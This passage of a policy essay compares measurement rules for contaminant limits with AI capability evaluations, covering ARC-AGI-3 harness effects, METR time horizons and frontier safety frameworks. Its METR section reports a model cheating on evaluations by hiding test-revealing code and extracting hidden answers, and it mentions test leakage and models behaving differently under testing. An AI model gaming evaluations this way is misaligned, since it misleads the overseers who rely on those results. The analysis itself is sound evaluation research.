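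However, guard bands do little to prevent findings caused by contamination. If the standard deviation of the measurement is 10% of the limit, a guard band of 1.645 standard deviations raises the action level in the model from 5 to 5.8 ng/mL and reduces the number of contaminated athletes flagged from about 71 to 55. Nearly all of the remaining 55 have more than 5 ng/mL of the drug in their urine, so a more accurate measurement would not clear them. Clearing them would require a higher limit or other evidence about the source of the drug.

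### Precise rules and open standards

An authority could leave each case to a tribunal instead of choosing a number. Economists of law have studied this as a choice between rules and standards. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, whereas an adjudicator gives a standard its content afterwards. For example, a rule might list the substances that nobody may release into a river, while a standard might forbid releasing "hazardous" substances and leave a court to decide which ones qualify.

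Rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more for people to interpret and for adjudicators to apply. Kaplow (1997) acknowledges in *General Characteristics of Rules* that Ehrlich and Posner (1974) had already made several of the points about costs and behaviour in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*. Suppose a numerical limit costs $500,000 to research and $1,000 per case to apply, while an open standard costs $50,000 to write and $10,000 per case. The limit becomes cheaper after 50 cases. Food and water authorities test far more samples than that, so a numerical limit is usually worth researching.

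A designated method is the most rule-like measurement clause because a producer can run the same test before selling anything. Performance criteria give less advance guidance because a producer does not know which qualifying test the inspector will use. A best available method gives the least. The law may forbid every trace from the start, but the concentration that leads to a penalty depends on an instrument that the laboratory may buy years after the conduct. This uncertainty burdens someone who unknowingly absorbs a banned drug much more than someone who can avoid it.

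Kaplow treats precision as a separate question. A law that sets one penalty for many pollutants, based on their average harm, deters the dangerous ones too little and the mild ones too much. The EU's single limit for most pesticides in drinking water has the same weakness. But more detailed rules cost more to write, learn and enforce, and they improve conduct only if people find it worthwhile to learn the details. Separate limits are therefore easiest to justify where toxicity varies widely and the regulated companies already test for each substance.

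### Costs outside the model

The model compares limits at a single moment, so it leaves out the cost of changing a measurement clause. Laboratories have to buy equipment and retrain staff, and companies may have to renegotiate contracts that name the old test. Shavell (2008) adds that past compliance reduces the net benefit of changing a rule. Suppose a factory spent $100,000 on equipment that meets the old requirement. A new factory could meet a stricter one for $120,000 and prevent another $60,000 of harm, so the extra $20,000 would be well spent. If the old factory had to replace all its equipment, it would spend $120,000 to prevent the same $60,000 of harm.

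Shavell concludes that rules should be more stable than they would be if lawmakers ignored past compliance, and that lawmakers should often exempt existing participants. But rules can also be too stable. Wansley (2016), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis as a Commitment Device*, points out that agencies usually weigh a rule's costs and benefits once, when they adopt it. That analysis goes out of date as science advances and technology gets cheaper, but the rule stays in place because regulated firms press to keep it and the agency has other priorities. A fixed review date for the measurement clause would address both concerns, because companies could plan for changes and the agency could not postpone them indefinitely.

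The total also doesn't show how a rule's mistakes are distributed. In the model, a contaminated athlete has a 7% chance of a finding at one laboratory and a 74% chance at the other. Even an authority that accepted the total number of false findings should object to that difference.

A low limit can also require extra tests. When WADA raised the reporting levels for the anti-inflammatory drugs prednisone and prednisolone in 2022, laboratories no longer needed a separate isotope test to report findings above the new levels, according to ONAD Monaco's *WADA publishes four 2022 technical documents for laboratories*.

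People also adapt to a test they know, as the traders who added melamine to milk did. Suppose all ten users in the model learn that the limit is 20 ng/mL and stop taking the drug earlier, so that their median concentration on the day of the test falls from 50 to 2 ng/mL. That limit then catches 0.2 of them on average instead of eight, while a limit of 5 ng/mL catches two and a limit of 0.5 ng/mL catches nine. With w at 100, the 0.5 ng/mL limit now has the lowest cost, at 832, compared with 869 for 5 ng/mL and 985 for 20 ng/mL.

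This is the best argument for sensitive tests, but the lowest limit still flags 729 contaminated athletes. Once users have a median of 2 ng/mL and contaminated athletes a median of 1, concentration hardly separates the two groups, so no limit works well. Unannounced tests at other times would help more, because they could catch users before their concentrations fell.

### Conditions that favour each design

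The best design depends mainly on what the number stands for, where traces come from and which mistake does more harm.

| Condition | Design it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The procedure defines the quantity | Designated method | Another test would measure something else |
| An established test measures well below the limit and is hard to manipulate | Designated method | A better test would change few verdicts |
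| Companies have invested heavily to comply, and the remaining risk is small | Designated method, with a review date | Frequent changes would cost more than they prevent |
| The substance has almost no innocent source | Best available method | Nearly every extra finding is a real violation |
| A missed case is far worse than a false one, and a finding leads first to an investigation | Best available method | Investigators can correct many false findings before anyone suffers a penalty |
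| Several good tests measure the same quantity, and tests are improving quickly | Performance criteria | Laboratories can switch without an amendment |
| Innocent traces are common and many laboratories do the testing | Performance criteria, with one decision limit for all | Better instruments do not add false findings, and everyone faces the same limit |

When these conditions conflict, an authority can use different designs for different decisions. For PCBs in a river, it could trace sources with the most sensitive test available and base fines on any test that can measure reliably at a published action level.

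## How far AI capability results depend on the test method

Threshold rules for AI models need a measurement clause as much as a limit on lead does, but tests of AI capability are less settled than tests for lead. Competent laboratories testing the same juice for lead might get results that differ by a factor of about two. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, scored one model's test runs in two ways and got figures that differed by a factor of more than 20 (METR 2026).

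### The parts of a capability evaluation

In a capability evaluation, evaluators give a model a set of tasks and record how well it does. They run it in a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. They also use prompts, tools, extra computing or further training to get the model to show its full ability, which is called elicitation. They need a limit on computing and a rule for deciding which attempts succeeded.

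METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes one way to combine these parts. The evaluators first use a small set of practice tasks to choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger, separate set, with limits on time and on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Software and people search the runs for cases where the model exploited a flaw in the test, and several reviewers settle the scores. The evaluators also check whether the token limit was too low. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

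Using separate practice tasks stops evaluators from tuning the harness to the scored tasks, but a failure can still be hard to interpret. A model that fails a programming task may lack the skill, but the harness may also have cut short an error message, or the model may have run out of tokens just before finishing. Evaluators who work harder to rule out the last two causes will usually report higher ability for the same model.

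### One model on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based puzzle games in which players must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Players are scored on how many actions they need compared with human testers, and they score lower if they need more.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives results for one model on two harnesses in September 2026. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (OpenAI calls this compaction) so that the model can reuse earlier work. Users can also set how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

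| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The best scores, 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter, come from different effort settings, but at maximum effort the gap is still 36 points. The table also shows that the effect of reasoning effort depends on the harness. Scores range from 17.5% to 62.7% across effort settings on the Standard harness, but vary by only about three points on the Provider Adapter. Two evaluators who each used a different harness would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether reasoning effort matters.

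Spending more didn't improve scores on the Standard harness. The cheapest run, at about $26,000, scored highest, while the most expensive, at almost $50,000, scored 35.2%. A rule that fixed the computing budget in dollars would therefore not ensure that tests were equally thorough.

OpenAI had already explained why the harness mattered so much in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which examined an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with an official score of 7.8%. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages, including the record of the model's earlier moves, once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

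OpenAI reran the public games with reasoning retained and with compaction instead of deletion. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, even though people can solve every game.

OpenAI was testing its own model and had an interest in a higher score. It also gives scores only for the two settings together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. But ARC Prize's results with Astra support the main finding, and they come from games outside the public set.

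Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, makes a more extreme claim. It reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with that harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. This is a vendor's result for its own product, so it needs an independent check. If it holds up, the large gap between Opus 5 and Astra on the Standard harness disappears when each model has a harness that suits it.

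According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many news reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a large improvement, but the reports also credited the newer model with gains that came from the software around it.

ARC Prize now publishes both results because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter better shows what a model can do when people use it with the features its developer built. For a rule about dangerous ability, the Provider Adapter result is usually closer to the risk, because someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to switch off its memory.

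### What a time horizon measures

METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a fitted curve predicts that the model will succeed with a given reliability. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's formula amounts to:

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β

Here t is the time an expert needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is eight hours and β is 1. The odds of success are then even on an eight-hour task and four to one, an 80% chance, on a two-hour task, so the model's 80% time horizon is two hours. If β were 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be eight hours, but the 80% horizon would be only half an hour.

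An eight-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the project, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can replace an experienced employee for a day. In a note for METR (2026), one of the method's main developers complains that many readers overstate the precision of the measurements.

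### Counting runs in which the model cheats

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the scoring rule can matter. METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed parts of the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness.

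| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task six times and succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly twice and cheats twice. Its success rate is 33% if the cheats count as failures, 50% if the evaluators discard them and 67% if they count as successes. On short tasks, this choice makes little difference to the horizon because there are plenty of other results. But METR had few long tasks, and discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data for several of them. The resulting interval for the horizon extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

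None of the treatments is clearly right. A model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, much as the nitrogen test overstated the protein in watered-down milk when traders added melamine. But finding and exploiting a flaw in software is itself a skill, and it might be the relevant one for a threshold on hacking ability.

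METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. It also believes prompts and task wording can influence how often a model cheats, so two evaluators with the same scoring rule might still get different horizons. Even METR's usual practice works only for cheating that reviewers notice, because an undetected cheat counts as a success.

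### Changes to the tasks and the statistics

A model's estimated time horizon can also change after the test if the task suite is revised. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a new version of its suite, which many people had treated as a standard measure. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The removals and changes affected 40% of the original tasks and mostly dealt with confusing descriptions, tasks that were easy to exploit and errors in the scoring code. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

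| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| One version of GPT-4 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |

The differences mostly fall within METR's margins of error, but estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made progress look faster. The doubling time for horizons, measured from 2023, fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it accepts that the revision slightly changed "the quantity being estimated".

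A time horizon is therefore a method-defined quantity, like loss on drying. If a rule set a time-horizon threshold of five hours, Claude Opus 4.5 would be below it on the old suite (4 hours 49 minutes) and above it on the new one (5 hours 20 minutes), so the rule would have to name the version of the suite.

METR changed its testing software at the same time, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software. With the new software, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 289 to 270 minutes and that of o3 from 94 to 78, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. The old software gave significantly higher scores for o3 and an older model, GPT-4o, and METR suspects that its harness elicited slightly better performance from them. On the new tasks, the three models compared had nearly the same horizons with either software. Replacing a harness therefore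 does not always change results as much as it did on ARC-AGI-3, where one harness discarded reasoning that the model needed.

METR had time horizons for 33 models on the old suite, but it could not re-estimate some of them on the new suite because those models were no longer publicly available.

A change in the statistical analysis can change a result without any new tests. In March, METR (2026) described a mistake it had just corrected in its curve fitting, a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, although the models, tasks and recorded attempts were unchanged.

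The shape of the curve matters most for the strongest models, because few tasks are long enough to show where they start to fail. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the formula gives a model only about a one in 720 chance of failing a one-minute task. Real models fail easy tasks more often than that, so the fitted curve is flatter and reaches 50% at a longer task length.

METR's published method can perversely lower a model's 50% horizon when its results improve. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Fitting other reasonable curves reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. The curve that best predicted results on tasks METR had left out gave all models the same slope, which the published method doesn't do.

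The human completion times used to calculate the horizons are also uncertain. METR has measured times for only five of the 31 tasks that it thinks would take a person eight hours or more, and it estimates the rest. It calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. When estimates are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be too high, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might reduce those horizons by about 30%, but METR cannot rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

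ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, points out that METR averages only the times of people who succeeded. Including the failures makes the tasks look harder and raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

In the same analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. That is more reassuring for forecasters than for anyone applying a threshold, because a threshold depends on the level a model has reached. METR's change of tasks alone also shortened the post-2023 doubling time by about a fifth, so the doubling time is less stable than the analysis suggests.

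### Long tasks and work that is hard to score

Any fixed set of tasks stops distinguishing between models once they can complete nearly all the tasks. In a February progress report, METR (2026) described its enlarged suite as "nearly saturated" less than a month after releasing it. None of the suite's tasks took longer than 30 hours, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on that suite are unreliable.

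METR published its next update in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

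Models do better on tasks that software can check, which are also the easiest tasks for developers to train them on. A suite of automatically scored tasks is therefore likely to overstate how well a model handles work in general. METR's research supports this, since performance dropped substantially when graders assessed the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This suggests a 50% horizon of roughly three hours or a little less on those tasks, whereas METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it tested in June, was 11.3 hours. The success rate also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

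Naam concludes from data like these, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. His case is good against the forecasts but weaker against the measurements, because METR states that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work and that its horizons do not apply to whole jobs. OpenAI's success rates are also estimates, and they may depend on which tasks researchers choose to give to agents. The two sets of figures describe different work, so neither can be used to correct the other.

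Whether a capability threshold should use real tasks or self-contained ones depends on the danger. If the developer is worried about AI automating its own research, success on real research tasks measures the risk more directly. Self-contained tasks may be adequate if the worry is that a model could break into a computer system, since software can check whether the attack worked.

### Where the chemical analogy holds

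The less noisy instrument did not change the reading for the contaminated drink, but the better solvent raised it. Similarly, some improvements to AI evaluations raise the measured result and others do not.

Adding tasks or attempts mostly reduces noise. When METR doubled the number of long tasks, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate, while the estimate rose by only 11%. Better elicitation works like the solvent in the drink example, where the oldest test recovered only 60% of the contaminant. When ARC Prize used the same Astra model with both harnesses, the second brought out ability that the first had missed. An evaluator who keeps an old harness will therefore tend to understate what models can do.

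The shortfall can also grow as developers train models to rely on new features that a fixed harness lacks. OpenAI, for example, trains and deploys its models to use their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards that reasoning handicaps them.

A chemist who knows what share of a substance a test recovers can correct the result. Evaluators can't apply a similar correction, because the share of capability that a harness misses varies too much for a single factor to work, just as one conversion could not serve both juice and jam. Changing the harness multiplied Sol's score on the public games by almost three, and Astra's by 1.6 at maximum effort and 5.6 at low effort.

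Evaluators also have no certified reference sample. A food laboratory can check its test on material with a known lead content, but nobody can supply a model whose time horizon is certified. Another test of the same model would only give a second result that depends on that test's own tasks and harness. Evaluators can establish only that a model has at least the ability it showed, provided it did the work without cheating, and a better harness next year may bring out more.

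Even that minimum requires some care, because tools can contribute to the score. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. Astra built search programs and models of the games, and ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of Astra and its tools. That seems right for code Astra wrote, since a user could get the same help from Astra. If the evaluators had supplied a program that already solved mazes, the score would have partly measured their ability, just as PCBs from a sample container add to the level measured in river water.

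A frozen test can also overstate ability if its items leak, because a model that saw the tasks or their solutions in training may remember an answer instead of working it out. About 15% of the tasks in METR's suite are public. Removing them cuts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, but changes most other models' horizons by only 5% to 10%.

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks. Nearly all of the difference comes from a handful of machine-learning tasks that involve improving a program's performance, and Opus 4.6 is good at such tasks elsewhere too. METR thinks the high scores are probably genuine. If so, the private tasks alone would understate the model's ability, and the drop reflects how much a few tasks can influence the result. Laboratories don't have this problem when they test juice for lead,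 because earlier tests don't affect how much lead a new sample contains. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

On ARC-AGI-3, every Astra result with the Provider Adapter was above 96%, which leaves almost no room to measure a stronger model. Chemistry instruments also have an upper limit, but a chemist can dilute a sample that is too concentrated tenfold, measure it again and multiply the result by ten. When a benchmark saturates, evaluators have to build harder tasks. For METR's suite, that means finding people to spend days on each task or accepting estimates of how long they would take.

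Athletes' stored samples are a closer parallel to AI models than food is in one respect, because a laboratory can retest them years later with better methods. Evaluators can do the same with a released model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that tested below a capability threshold at release could therefore test above it months later without any change to the model.

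## Choosing a measurement rule for AI capability thresholds

The measurement clause for a capability threshold therefore also has to cover the months after release. AI developers wrote the first such clauses for themselves, and European and Californian laws now attach duties to them.

### What developers have undertaken to do

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. OpenAI commits to testing models at their most capable settings, in a version that almost never refuses, and with the "best presently-available scaffolds" (the software built around a model). The aim is to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the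 model. If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and retrain it, its testers should retrain it too.

This is a best available method, and OpenAI accepts that any single result is a lower bound on what the model can do. It promises to watch for better techniques and reassess its evaluations "as needed", but sets no date. The framework applies to new or updated deployments, so it doesn't require OpenAI to retest a model already on sale if an outsider publishes a better harness for it.

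OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, and its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, weighs the results with other evidence. The committee can ask for deeper tests. Outside evaluators may take part in these, but only "when available and feasible".

OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It doesn't appear to have published the new version by the end of November. In the 2025 version, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. But on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it placed Astra at that level for cybersecurity under the existing framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document that relates its practices to European and Californian law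 and keeps the framework as their foundation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now specifies less about how capabilities will be assessed. The 2025 edition had a chapter on capability assessment, with a preliminary assessment, a comprehensive one and a decision. Version 3.4 (2026), in force since 8 July, has no such chapter. Anthropic explains that AI is changing too fast for it to specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It plans to argue its case in published Risk Reports, which it aims to have independent experts review. It also concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

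A model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI has automated research. If more hardware and better algorithms together normally multiply "effective" computing by nine in a year, the doubled rate would multiply it by 81. Applying this threshold requires choosing how to measure progress, and that choice can affect the result. When METR changed the tasks it uses, that change alone shortened its estimated doubling time by about a fifth.

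OpenAI and Anthropic both fix one useful part of the measurement, the baseline. OpenAI compares the help a model gives a would-be weapon maker with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic compares a model's help in developing novel weapons with the best AI of 2023. Suppose the threshold is a gain of 25 percentage points, and novices complete 5% of a dangerous task with 2021 tools, 20% with this year's model and 35% with next year's. Next year's model crosses the threshold because it adds 30 points to the 2021 result. If the baseline were the previous year's tools, each model would add only 15 points, and a long series of models could make the task easy without any of them crossing the threshold.

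Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses early warning evaluations. It sets an alert threshold below the dangerous level, which is meant to ensure that a model triggers the alert before it can reach that level between two rounds of testing. DeepMind also tries to equip models with suitable scaffolding, but it has more freedom to choose the scaffolding than OpenAI's wording allows.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Many of the commitments used phrases such as "as appropriate", and seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The scores measure companies' written commitments, not their conduct, and predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework.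 They still suggest that outsiders would struggle to show that a company had broken its own measurement clause.

### What the law adds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can decide that a model trained with less computing also poses systemic risk. The Commission can amend the figure without new legislation, for example when algorithms or hardware become more efficient.

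Companies can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories agree to use evaluations and elicitation that are at least "state of the art", and their testers' resources should match those of the people who might realistically misuse the model. For their most capable models, signatories generally have to update their reports to the EU's AI Office every six months. They also have to use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The code uses a compute figure to decide which models it covers and a best available method to measure them, and its timetable is more definite than OpenAI's.

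California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. It requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and a company that violates its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to make vague commitments. A promise to retest "as needed" is much harder to break than a promise to retest every six months, which sets a definite deadline.

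### The case for a frozen test

A regulator could publish one set of tasks, one harness, one computing budget and one scoring rule, and make every developer use them for years. Scores would then be comparable across companies, and no developer could choose an easier test.

A frozen test also avoids penalizing developers for testing thoroughly. Suppose two companies have equally capable models and the threshold is a score of 50%. One makes a modest effort at elicitation and reports 46%. The other builds a better harness, reports 52%, and has to pay for safeguards that its rival avoids. Any rule that lets developers decide how much effort to make rewards the first company, while a frozen test would give both the same score.

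But that score would increasingly understate what the models can do. The regulator couldn't compensate by lowering the threshold, because the shortfall varies too much for a single correction, as the ARC-AGI-3 results showed. Leaked or saturated tasks would add to the problem.

A frozen test can still show that a model is over the threshold, but it is less reliable for showing that a model is under it. Method 608 had the same weakness when it was used to show that discharges were within their limits.

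### The case for best available elicitation

The best argument for OpenAI's approach is that the threshold exists because of what people could do with the model. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers will choose whichever harness works. Missing a dangerous model could also do far more harm than adding safeguards to a harmless one, and a finding leads first to safeguards, not punishment. A best available method works well under these conditions.

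The difficulty is that the developer decides when to stop looking for better methods. In an October 2024 review, kept in its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. These included chain-of-thought prompting, in which the evaluator asks the model to reason step by step, and best-of-N, in which the model makes several attempts and the evaluator keeps the best.

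Best-of-N alone can make a large difference. If a model has a 10% chance of writing a working exploit on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in ten is:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

An attacker can easily tell which attempt worked by running each one, so 65% reflects the risk better than 10%. Anthropic thought it probably had not substantially underestimated its models, and it deserves credit for disclosing the gap. Outsiders probably would not have found the gap, because they rarely have a version of the model that doesn't refuse, the developer's internal harness, or enough computing power to repeat the tests.

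### Training compute and perplexity as proxies

Training compute is much easier to check. For a standard model, a common approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold of 10^25. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10^25, just over the threshold. This calculation doesn't depend on a test harness or scoring rule. The developer can do it before training starts, and an auditor can compare the answer with records of how many chips ran and for how long.

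However, the extra two trillion tokens would make little difference to what the model could do, and training compute becomes a less accurate measure of ability over time. If the compute needed to reach the same ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model equivalent to one that took 10^25 operations would take only about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later, far below the threshold. A better harness, or more time to reason when people use the model, also improves what it can do without adding to its training compute.

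The Commission can amend the 10^25 figure, but it would first have to decide which of the figure's two purposes matters more. If the figure marks a dangerous level of ability, the Commission should lower it as algorithms improve. But the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and developers now train those with much more computing than in 2024, which is a reason to raise the figure.

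The figure makes more sense as a way to decide which models need testing. If a harmless model crosses it, the developer only has to run some evaluations, and the Commission can still designate a dangerous model that falls below it.

OpenAI has proposed a proxy that might follow ability more closely. In November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* for comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen, with lower values meaning better prediction. If a model's natural log-perplexity is 0.99, its perplexity is e^0.99, or about 2.7, so on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

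| Model or range | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A 2026 model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Next range | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further abilities that nobody can yet name |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none would cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The limit is still only a proposal, but OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* supports thresholds of this kind and calls perplexity the closest approximation to a model's IQ.

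Perplexity reflects better algorithms as well as more hardware. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes this point in its favour, and Mowshowitz considers perplexity a good candidate for tracking progress. Greater efficiency, which a compute limit would miss, seems to account for much of the recent acceleration.

The measure would need a strict definition before anyone could enforce it. OpenAI's numbers come from its own internal code, which other companies can't test their models on. The score also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. If two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total error of 200, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead would solve that problem. Developers would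 also need a shared, secret set of texts, since a company trying to stay within a limit would have a reason to choose texts that its model predicts badly.

OpenAI acknowledges that teaching a model to reason step by step greatly increases its ability without lowering its perplexity. Evaluators also can't tell from a perplexity of 2.0 whether a model is better at biology or at hacking. Like training compute, perplexity could help decide when to test a model, but it can't replace a test of the dangerous ability itself.

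### Precautionary classification

Sometimes an evaluation can neither show that a model has a dangerous ability nor rule it out. Suppose the threshold is a 10% success rate on a difficult attack, and a model fails all 20 of its attempts. A model with a true success rate of 14% would do the same in about one in 20 such tests, so the result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate up to 14%. Evaluators would need 29 failures in a row to rule out 10% at that confidence. That would account for bad luck, but not for the possibility that the model would succeed more often with a better harness.

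Under precautionary classification, the developer treats such a model as having reached the threshold until better evidence shows otherwise. This is the same choice as guarded acceptance for a product whose failure could injure someone. How much doubt should trigger it depends on the costs:

classify if p > c ÷ (c + L)

Here p is the probability that the model is over the threshold, c is the cost of unnecessary safeguards, and L is the expected harm from leaving out necessary ones. If L is 19 times c, the developer should classify the model as over the threshold once p exceeds 5%. Nobody knows p or L precisely, but the formula shows why "probably below the threshold" is not good enough when the harm could be severe.

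In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 before it had determined that the model required them. It took a more limited precaution with Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026, it concluded that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective than it liked. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to the analysis of misalignment risks that its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

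OpenAI's handling of Astra shows the advantage of acting early. In early August, it announced that the model might be Critical for cybersecurity and paused some of the work on it. By 18 August, Axios reports, it had also paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. Part of the pressure to pause came from another unreleased model's breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. After more tests, OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical. If it had waited for that result, the work would have continued for some weeks under weaker controls.

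Precautionary classification causes a problem if it becomes permanent. Once tests can no longer rule out an ability in any new model, every new model gets the same classification and the threshold no longer distinguishes between them. A precautionary classification should therefore come with a description of the evidence that would end it. It should also carry the same duties as a confirmed one, or developers will prefer to leave it uncertain whether their models have the ability.

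### A combined clause

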